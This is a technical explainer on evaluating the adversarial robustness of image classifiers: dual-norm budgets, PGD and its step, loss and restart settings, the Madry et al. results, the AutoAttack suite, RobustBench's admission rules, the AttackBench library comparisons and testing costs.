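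Under an $\ell_2$ budget, changing one of the four values leaves less of the budget for the others, and the best change is proportional to the weights. At a budget of 0.1 it is (−0.079, 0.026, −0.053, −0.013), which lowers the score by about 0.38 and leaves a margin of 0.12, so the answer does not flip. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, the attacker should use the whole budget on the value with the largest weight.

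All three cases follow from one rule. For a budget $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \, \|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The $\ell_q$ norm is called the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are duals of each other, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual.

| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of the weights | Drop in score at 0.1 | Margin left | Budget that brings the margin to zero |
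|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 6.5 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.077 |
| $\ell_2$ | 3.77 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.132 |
| $\ell_1$ | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.167 |

The last column is the margin divided by the dual norm. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) applies the same formula to neural networks, with the difference between two class scores as the margin and the difference between their gradients in place of $w$. For a network, the result is only an estimate because the gradient changes with the image.

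For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method is the strongest possible $\ell_\infty$ attack if we ignore the need to keep pixels in their valid range. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

In a neural network, the best direction at the original image may be a poor one by the end of a full-size step. Carlini and colleagues point out that the one-step method was proposed to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not as a strong test of robustness, and they advise against using it alone. For example, Dong and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and an ensemble defence called ADP both had 56.0% accuracy under the one-step attack at 8/255. Under an attack that took many small steps, the adversarially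 trained model kept 48.3% accuracy and ADP kept 12.2%.

### Many small steps

PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step. The full procedure for one image is:

1. Draw a random change from the allowed set and add it to the image.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current altered image.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$. Under $\ell_\infty$, add $\alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$. Under $\ell_2$, add $\alpha \, g / \|g\|_2$, which has length $\alpha$ and keeps the proportions of the gradient.
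4. Project back onto the budget. Under $\ell_\infty$, cut every entry of the total change $\delta$ to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Under $\ell_2$, if $\delta$ is longer than $\epsilon$, multiply it by $\epsilon / \|\delta\|_2$.
5. Clip every colour value to between 0 and 1.
6. If the model now gets the image wrong, save the image and stop. Otherwise keep a copy if its loss is the highest so far, and return to step 2 until the steps run out.
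7. Start again from a new random change, as many times as planned.

An image counts as robust only if it was not misclassified at any step of any restart. The clipping in step 5 cannot make the perturbation exceed the budget, because the original image lies in the valid range and clipping only moves pixel values closer to the original ones. The method is called "descent" by convention, although the attack increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

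In the linear example, suppose the attack starts from the unaltered image and takes steps of 0.025. Each step lowers the margin by 0.1625, so it goes from 0.5 to 0.3375, 0.175, 0.0125 and finally −0.15. The projection cancels any further steps. PGD produces the same image as the one-step attack, as it always does when the gradient is constant. It improves on the one-step attack only where the loss surface bends and the best direction for some pixels changes along the way.

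The check in step 6 is easy to leave out. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tests for an error at every step of every restart. But Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) runs all its steps without checking. This wastes computation, and a tester who looks only at the final image may miss an error from earlier in the run.

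The sign in step 3 is a good default, though methods that make better use of the raw gradient can match it. With raw steps in the linear example, the value with weight 3 would reach its limit six times as fast as the value with weight 0.5. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the same lag on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. After seven signed steps, 86.9% of pixel values had reached the edge of the budget and robust accuracy was 43.19%, compared with 59.1% and 44.54% after seven raw steps.

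Yang and colleagues partly blame the projection, which discards whatever the raw gradient steps have built up beyond the limit. Their attack instead keeps an unclipped running total of the raw steps and gives the model a clipped copy. In 19 tests on three datasets, this attack left lower robust accuracy than ordinary PGD in 17, by at most 1.15 percentage points, and the same accuracy in the other two. Its step size is harder to choose, because raw gradients are small and vary from model to model. Yang and colleagues had to search step sizes from 1 into the tens of thousands, whereas for signed steps they tried only seven values between $0.2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues also say they used the sign because it makes the step size simpler to choose.

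### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A random start may put a pixel value at one end of its allowed range when the best value is at the other end, $2\epsilon$ away. The step size times the number of steps should therefore be at least $2\epsilon$, and preferably several times that, since pixel values can change direction between steps. Twenty steps of 2/255 cover 40/255, which is ample for a budget of 8/255. Forty steps of 0.01, which Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, can move a pixel value by at most 0.4, less than the full range of 0.6.

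Steps that are too large overshoot, but the best step size varies from model to model. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with steps of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$ on 43 models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes. On average, $\epsilon/4$ worked best when combined with momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. A step of $2\epsilon$ did worst on most models but best on a few with misleading gradients, where Croce and Hein think it acted as a kind of informed random search. A tester can try several step sizes on each model or use an attack that adjusts the step automatically.

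When PGD succeeds on an image, it usually does so within a few steps. Doldo and colleagues attacked 12 robust models with up to 1,000 steps of size $\epsilon/4$, starting from the unaltered image. The median number of steps in successful attacks was three for 11 of the models and two for the other. Three steps can change a pixel value by at most three quarters of the budget $\epsilon$, so at least half of the successful attacks on each model did not need the full budget.

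Nearly all the computation goes into images that the model keeps classifying correctly, and much of it is wasted. A signed step of fixed size often moves the image outside the perturbation budget, the projection moves it back, and the attack ends up alternating between the same few points. If the model is deterministic, an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path forever, so the tester can stop it there. Doldo and colleagues added this stopping rule to PGD and got exactly the same robust accuracies as without it. The rule cut gradient computations by about 90% on four of their five ImageNet models, but by less than 2% on two of the four CIFAR-100 models, where the attack rarely settled into a cycle within 1,000 steps.

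Cycles also help explain why restarts can succeed where extra steps fail, because a new starting point gives an attack stuck in a cycle a different path. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which studies a relative of PGD, likewise found that robust accuracy kept falling as the number of restarts rose.

### Which loss, and which wrong answer

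The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives the correct class. Writing $z_i$ for the score of class $i$ before the model converts scores to probabilities, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \, \nabla_x z_i.$$

If the model is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other $p_i$ is almost 0. Both terms of the gradient are then so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack step doesn't change the image. Croce and Hein found this on one CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, made PGD work much better.

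The second term also spreads the attacker's effort, because it pushes towards a blend of all the wrong classes. A margin loss aims at the strongest rival alone:

$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink as the model grows confident. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. A third loss, based on a ratio of score differences, did about as well on average as the margin loss and failed less badly in its worst cases. Cross-entropy still works better on some models, including those of Mądry and colleagues, so it is worth running at least two losses.

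Aiming at several wrong classes in turn and counting any success often finds more errors than an untargeted attack, even though an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks reduce confidence in the right answer, while targeted ones raise confidence in a particular wrong answer, so the two searches can end at different images. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of an untargeted attack with one run at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models. The difference was 1.75 percentage points on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model and over 12 points on another. The targeted attack had nearly twice as many runs, which may account for some of the smaller gains. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

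### Checking that the attack has converged

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps and continuing until the curve is flat. A quicker check is to double the number of steps and see whether robust accuracy falls. They report that with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, though some models have needed a million. They see little reason to limit the number of steps, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 but not 1,000. Other signs that the attack isn't working properly are a loss that repeatedly moves in the wrong direction on a single image, and a many-step attack that does worse than the one-step attack.

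A flat curve shows that this particular attack has stopped making progress, even if a better attack could lower accuracy much further. A model from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) kept 57.4% accuracy under the standard attack and 57.2% under 100 steps, so it would have passed the doubling test. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 test images and got 52.9%. That figure could easily be off by a point or two in either direction because the sample was small. But Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack against the same model on all 10,000 test images and got 54.92%, which confirms that the flat curve was misleading.

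The convergence check should vary more than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest around ten random starts and several step sizes, and a second loss and a set of target classes are also easy to add. Anyone publishing the score should report all of these settings, because "PGD accuracy" without them can refer to attacks of very different strength.

### The experiments behind PGD's reputation

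Mądry and colleagues used PGD for training and testing. On MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network against PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet widened tenfold against PGD with seven steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of the two trained networks under different attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
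| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, fewer steps | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, more steps | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
| PGD on a margin loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD images made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

An MNIST network with ordinary training had 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% accuracy under the one-step attack, so adversarial training had greatly improved robustness. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved robustness less and somewhat lowered clean accuracy from the 95.2% that the same wide network reached with ordinary training.

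Training against the fast gradient sign method instead of PGD did not work at these budgets. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces but had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD also failed for small networks, which predicted the same class for every image even though they could learn the task well from clean images. Larger networks had lower loss on attacked images.

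Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from each dataset, until the loss stopped rising. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set would be, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does. On this view PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary (one that uses gradients but not curvature), and a network that resists PGD should resist every other attack of this type. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but thought gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

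Later attacks found somewhat more errors in the same networks. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, a suite of attacks, lowered the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and the MNIST model's from 89.62% to 88.50%. On CIFAR-10, one attack in the suite lowered accuracy to 44.28% by itself. Like PGD, it uses gradients, but with a different loss and a set of target classes. On MNIST, the strongest single attack was Square Attack, which lowered accuracy to 88.56%. It tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the model's output scores, not gradients. The suite's gradient attacks left accuracy at 90.57% or higher, although they had fewer restarts than Mądry and colleagues had given PGD.

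Croce and Hein's automatic-step attack also reached a higher cross-entropy loss on these models than any fixed step size they tried, even when the fixed-step attacks ran for 1,000 steps. A gradient method could therefore find better maxima. The 100,000 restarts had shown that one algorithm keeps stopping at about the same loss, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that no higher loss can be reached. The conjecture was also about loss, whereas a robustness test counts errors, and the margin-loss results show that the attack that raises cross-entropy most does not always cause the most errors.

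PGD remains a good first attack. With 1,000 steps and no restarts, it came within one percentage point of the published AutoAttack scores on four of the five ImageNet models that Doldo and colleagues tested, within three points on their CIFAR-10 models and within seven on their CIFAR-100 models. Their claim that plain PGD often beats the automatic-step attack is doubtful. It rests on seven CIFAR models. For one of these, they report 69.35% robust accuracy under the automatic-step attack, but Croce and Hein had got 61.74% with a fifth as many steps. Doldo and colleagues' plain PGD score for that model, about 62%, agrees with Croce and Hein's result, so the most likely explanation is a fault in Doldo and colleagues' run of the automatic-step attack.

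### What the path of an attack reveals

PGD produces a series of altered images, and a robustness score uses only whether one of them caused an error. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether the rest of the path also carries information about a model's robustness. Durgule used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 grayscale images of clothing in ten classes, and trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers. One version had ordinary training, and the other two trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, one with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Durgule measured robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images, using PGD with 20 steps and three restarts.

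| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each model, Durgule then did a single 20-step run on 3,000 images that the model had classified correctly. Durgule recorded the loss at each step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated), and the step at which the model first gave a wrong answer.

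The ordinary model's loss rose sharply, while the loss curves of the two adversarially trained models stayed close together, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Gradient alignment differed between these two, but the more robust model had the less steady gradients, so taking steady gradients as a sign of robustness would be misleading here. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust model trained at 0.2. Steps to failure separated the three models most clearly. The ordinary model mostly failed at the first step, the model trained at 0.1 failed at points scattered over the run, and the model trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps.

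Steps to failure has an advantage over average loss because the share of images that never fail is the robust accuracy of that run on those images. Average loss doesn't determine the number of errors. If ten images each have a loss of 0.4, the model gives the right class a probability of 67% for each image and classifies them all correctly. If nine images have a loss of 0.05 and one has a loss of 3.55, the average is the same, but the last image is misclassified.

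Durgule's comparison of the two adversarially trained models is weaker than it first appears because it mixes two attack budgets. The similar loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, while the 60-point gap in robust accuracy is at 0.2. At 0.1 the models score 72.98% and 75.26%, so their loss curves should be similar. Steps to failure can also have separated the models only to a limited extent at 0.1, because most images that were classified correctly before the attack stay correctly classified after it (about 85% for the first model and 89% for the second). Loss curves from attacks at 0.2, where the models differ, would be a fairer test of whether the loss can reveal a difference in robustness.

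## Standard attack suites and leaderboards: AutoAttack and RobustBench

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence mostly tested it with PGD or a weaker attack, and each team chose its own loss, step size, number of steps and restarts. Published scores therefore depended on the strength of the attack as well as the robustness of the model. Croce and Hein showed how much this distorted comparisons by running the same attacks on different teams' models. Among the CIFAR-10 models they tested with a budget of 8/255, the two with the highest published scores, 68.7% and 66.9%, kept only 36.45% and 26.93% accuracy. An older model by Mądry and colleagues did better than both, keeping 44.04% against a published score of 47.04%.

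The errors in the published scores varied too much for a simple correction to fix them. One team had overstated its CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy by 0.27 percentage points and another by 39.97. Running the attacks for more steps would not have helped much either, because attacks with a fixed step size usually stop improving early in the run.

AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein built for their test, fixes all these settings in advance. The tester supplies only the model, the images, the norm and $\epsilon$. The standard version runs four attacks:

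| Attack | Information used | What it looks for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | Any error within the budget | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | Gradients | A chosen wrong class within the budget | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB, targeted | Gradients | The smallest change that gives a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
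| Square Attack | Output scores | Any error within the budget | Up to 5,000 queries |

### Auto-PGD: a step size that adjusts itself

Auto-PGD adds two things to PGD: momentum, and a step size that shrinks when progress slows. Let $x_k$ be the altered image after $k$ steps, $\eta$ the step size, and $g_k$ the step direction (under $\ell_\infty$, the sign of the gradient). The next image is

$$z = P(x_k + \eta\, g_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big),$$

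where $P$ projects onto the allowed set. Ordinary PGD would simply move to $z$. Auto-PGD goes three quarters of the way and adds a quarter of its previous move. Suppose a pixel value has just jumped from the bottom of its allowed range to the top, and the gradient now points back down. With a large step, PGD would send it straight back to the bottom, and it could bounce like this indefinitely. With momentum, it lands in the middle.

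The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, the full width of the allowed range. The attack reviews it at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The highest loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step size there.

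After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and can fall to 2/255 only after step 57. The attack therefore explores the allowed set widely at first and then refines the best image found. The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so a longer run explores for longer. In Croce and Hein's tests, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended higher.

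Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes. Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy loss and on 37 with a margin loss. The average gain over the most reliable fixed-step version was only about one percentage point with either loss. Most of the exceptions were the few models with misleading gradients, where steps of $2\epsilon$ work better.

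### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Changing the loss made a bigger difference than changing the step rule. Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein introduced. "Logits" are the class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct class, $z_r$ the score of its strongest rival, and $s_k$ the $k$-th highest of all the scores. The loss is

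$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

For example, if the correct class scores 5 and the other classes score 3 and 1, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5 because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in both differences. Neither operation affects the model's predictions. Cross-entropy, however, falls from 0.14 to zero when the scores are multiplied by 1,000, and its gradient also falls to zero.

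The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model classifies an image correctly and is positive only when it misclassifies one. The loss is divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which favours images where one wrong class scores nearly as high as the correct class and the rest score lower. On individual models, attacks using the plain margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the DLR loss, and at most 5 points lower.

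The targeted version aims at a particular wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}.$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-highest class. With the old denominator, the loss for a correctly classified image would then always be −1, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. The formula needs at least four classes, so the standard suite is not appropriate for a two-class model.

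On the CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients rounded to zero, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the targeted version lowered it to 41.16%.

### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, is a minimum-norm attack, which succeeds in AutoAttack if the change it finds is within $\epsilon$. At each step it treats the boundary between two classes as flat, as it is in a linear classifier. The original version compares the correct class with every other class at every step, which takes too much time and memory when there are 1,000 classes. AutoAttack's targeted version compares the correct class with one other class at a time.

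Square Attack uses only the model's output scores. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on. On most models it is weaker than the other three attacks, but it still works when a model's gradients are useless.

### Taking the worst case image by image

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the final score can be lower than the score under any one attack. The table shows results for five CIFAR-10 models, each named after the researchers who proposed it.

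| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% | 57.23% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
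| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On Kim and Wang's model, the combined score is more than a point below FAB's alone because the attacks succeeded on partly different images. The other rows show why a suite needs attacks that work differently. The cross-entropy attack almost completely failed on Pang and colleagues' model, though two of the other attacks reduced its robust accuracy to zero. FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao and colleagues' model, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, and only Square Attack showed how weak the model was. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best one on any model, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some model.

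Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for 8. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack found robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from a PGD attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Some of the smaller differences may reflect different test images, since several papers used only part of the test set.

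For randomized models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step to reduce the noise. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct classification. All nine scores they checked this way fell, seven by more than 10 points.

The name "AutoAttack" covers several versions. According to *AutoAttack*, the notes to Croce and Hein's (2020) code, the suite switched to targeted attacks in August 2020, so earlier scores come from a somewhat different version. The notes also describe a slower version that adds untargeted attacks with five restarts, a version for randomised models, and a 2021 extension to $\ell_1$ budgets. Croce and Hein recommend the suite as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

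### RobustBench and its admission rules

Scores are comparable only if the budgets and datasets match as well. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up in 2020, fixes both and runs AutoAttack on each model independently of its submitters. It has tracks for $\ell_\infty$ budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and for $\ell_2$ budgets on CIFAR-10. Other tracks measure accuracy on ordinary corruptions such as fog, with no attacker. They average the score over corruption types and severities, so it does not measure worst-case accuracy. Croce and colleagues listed adversarial patches only as a possible future track.

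A model has to meet three conditions to enter:

- **Its gradients are not zero almost everywhere.** If a model first rounds its input to a few levels, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded input the same. The gradient is then zero and gives an attack no direction.
- **It gives the same output every time.** A randomised model can be right on one run and wrong on the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition, and the randomness also makes gradients noisy.
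- **It does not solve an optimisation problem for each prediction.** Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

These rules exclude models for being hard to test, and an excluded model may still be robust. Croce and colleagues accept that this could bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist for such models. They are strict because defences of these kinds have often made gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. In their software notes, they say this criticism does not apply to randomised defences that come with a proof.

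Entrants must also have a public paper and share the model's weights with the maintainers. Croce and colleagues may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the score as unverified. They also mark models trained on extra data, which tends to raise both clean and robust accuracy.

AutoAttack tests every model in the same way, so researchers could end up designing defences that resist it and little else. To guard against this, RobustBench's maintainers also accept results from outside attacks, including adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. A separate column gives the "best known" accuracy, the lowest found by AutoAttack or any accepted outside test. The RobustBench website presents AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. Their results often barely differ. For one CIFAR-10 model from 2021, accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and fell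 to 66.56% when another targeted attack was added.

The outside check mattered much more for Xiao and colleagues' model. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The standard results already contained a warning sign, because Square Attack doesn't use gradients and should not do much better than attacks that do. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. When Croce and colleagues described the benchmark, this was the only model on the leaderboard with such a warning.

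### The attack can change the ranking

PGD would still rank models correctly if it overstated every model's accuracy by the same amount. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which compares robust models with human judgements, provides scores to check this. It reports accuracy under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack for 21 ImageNet models, using the same 1,000 images and $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. For the 17 models in its supplementary list, PGD accuracy was 1.1 to 6.0 points higher than AutoAttack accuracy, with an average difference of 3.0 points.

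The model with the 6-point difference, a wide ResNet called WRN-50-2, loses its lead over XCiT-S12, a small transformer. Four other pairs also swap places. The table shows this pair and two of the others:

| Model | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-50-2 (Chen and colleagues) | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Swin-L (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | 58.9% | 55.5% |
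| ViT-B with convolutional stem (Singh and colleagues) | 57.9% | 56.0% |
| Swin-L (Xu and colleagues) | 64.4% | 61.4% |
| Swin-L (ARES library) | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The models in the last pair are two versions of the same transformer design, and which one ranks first among all 21 models depends on which attack is used.

Such reversals are rare, affecting 5 of the 210 possible pairs, and AutoAttack overturned no lead larger than 2.4 points. Some of the new leads are also too small to mean much. XCiT-S12 beats WRN-50-2 by seven images out of 1,000, which a different sample could easily reverse. It is safer to conclude that WRN-50-2's 24-image lead under PGD came from the weakness of the attack. PGD can separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank models that are two or three points apart.

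### AttackBench: the same attack in different libraries

AutoAttack's four component attacks were chosen in 2020, and other attacks might now do better. Tests on one or two well-known models cannot show whether they do, because the best attacks now get almost identical scores on those models. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, for example, Croce and colleagues found a difference of only 0.03 points between the best and second-best attack.

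*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) made a much broader comparison. It tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some without any defence. The implementations came from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, with a prediction and a gradient computation each counting as one pass.

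The benchmark scores an attack on the whole curve of accuracy against budget. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. Together these changes give the curve of an imaginary best attack. If $A$ is the area under the curve for the attack being scored, $A^*$ the area for the best attack, $\rho$ the model's clean accuracy, and $\epsilon_0$ the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, then

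$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

An attack that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores 0, and one that always finds the smallest known change scores 1. For example, with a clean accuracy of 0.9 and $\epsilon_0$ = 10, the full rectangle has an area of 9. If the best attack leaves an area of 3 and a second attack leaves 4, the second attack's optimality is 5/6, or 83%. Cinà and colleagues average the result over models. The measure does not account for a small change that all the attacks missed.

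The targeted version of Auto-PGD came first under $\ell_\infty$ on both datasets, with an optimality of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. Under $\ell_2$, the minimum-norm attack DDN led, although Auto-PGD matched its 92.9% on CIFAR-10. Under $\ell_1$, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10, and Auto-PGD led narrowly on ImageNet but took three times as long. Under $\ell_0$, which AutoAttack does not cover, σ-zero led. None of these leading attacks uses a fixed step size. None reached 100% optimality either, which supports combining attacks.

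The choice of library mattered as much as the choice of attack. Under $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9% in its inventors' code and about 26% in the ART library. With no limit on the size of the change, the two versions fooled the models on 100% and 98.8% of images, but the ART version usually needed much larger changes, which lowered its optimality.

Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting. ART restarts the attack five times, while the original code runs it once. Auto-PGD works at a fixed perturbation budget, so the benchmark had to try different budgets to find the smallest one that worked. With five restarts, the search used up its 2,000 passes before it reached small budgets. In a test at a single perturbation budget with no cap on computation, extra restarts would make the attack stronger. The 26% is therefore a reason to check default settings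 and does not show that ART's version is broken.

On ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$, the inventors' code had an optimality of 39.1%, compared with 97.0% for the version in a library called AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. This may not fully explain the gap, because the original was among the best attacks on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, such as an attack in one library that crashes on certain labels. Anyone reporting a score should therefore name the attack, the library, its version and any changed defaults.

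### Cost and shortcuts

AutoAttack is slowest on the most robust models, because an image that survives goes through every part of the suite: 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 queries. On one large CIFAR-10 network with 71.07% robust accuracy, a full run took 23.5 hours:

| Attack | Time | Further images broken |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 0.5 hours | 1,937 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 3.5 hours | 282 |
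| FAB, targeted | 6.3 hours | 1 |
| Square Attack | 13.2 hours | 0 |

For an ordinary adversarially trained network, the two Auto-PGD attacks alone give nearly the same score as the full suite. FAB and Square Attack took 83% of the time and found one error in 10,000 images. But the tester does not know in advance whether a model is ordinary. Without Square Attack, the score of Xiao and colleagues' model would have been more than 10 points too high. Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST models in the 2020 study, and tied for strongest on the ninth. A sensible compromise is to use only the Auto-PGD attacks while developing a model and the full suite for the published score.

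Testing fewer images shortens the test proportionally but makes the score noisier. The software notes by Croce and colleagues include a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images, in which the two Auto-PGD attacks leave a model with 52% accuracy. The full suite leaves the same model with 59.53% on all 10,000 images. The weaker test gave the lower score because the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) with 50 images is about 7 points. For a model with 50% robust accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.7 with 5,000, the number in the notes' example command for ImageNet. Testing two models on the same images usually reduces the error in the difference between them, but measuring gaps of under a point still takes several thousand images.

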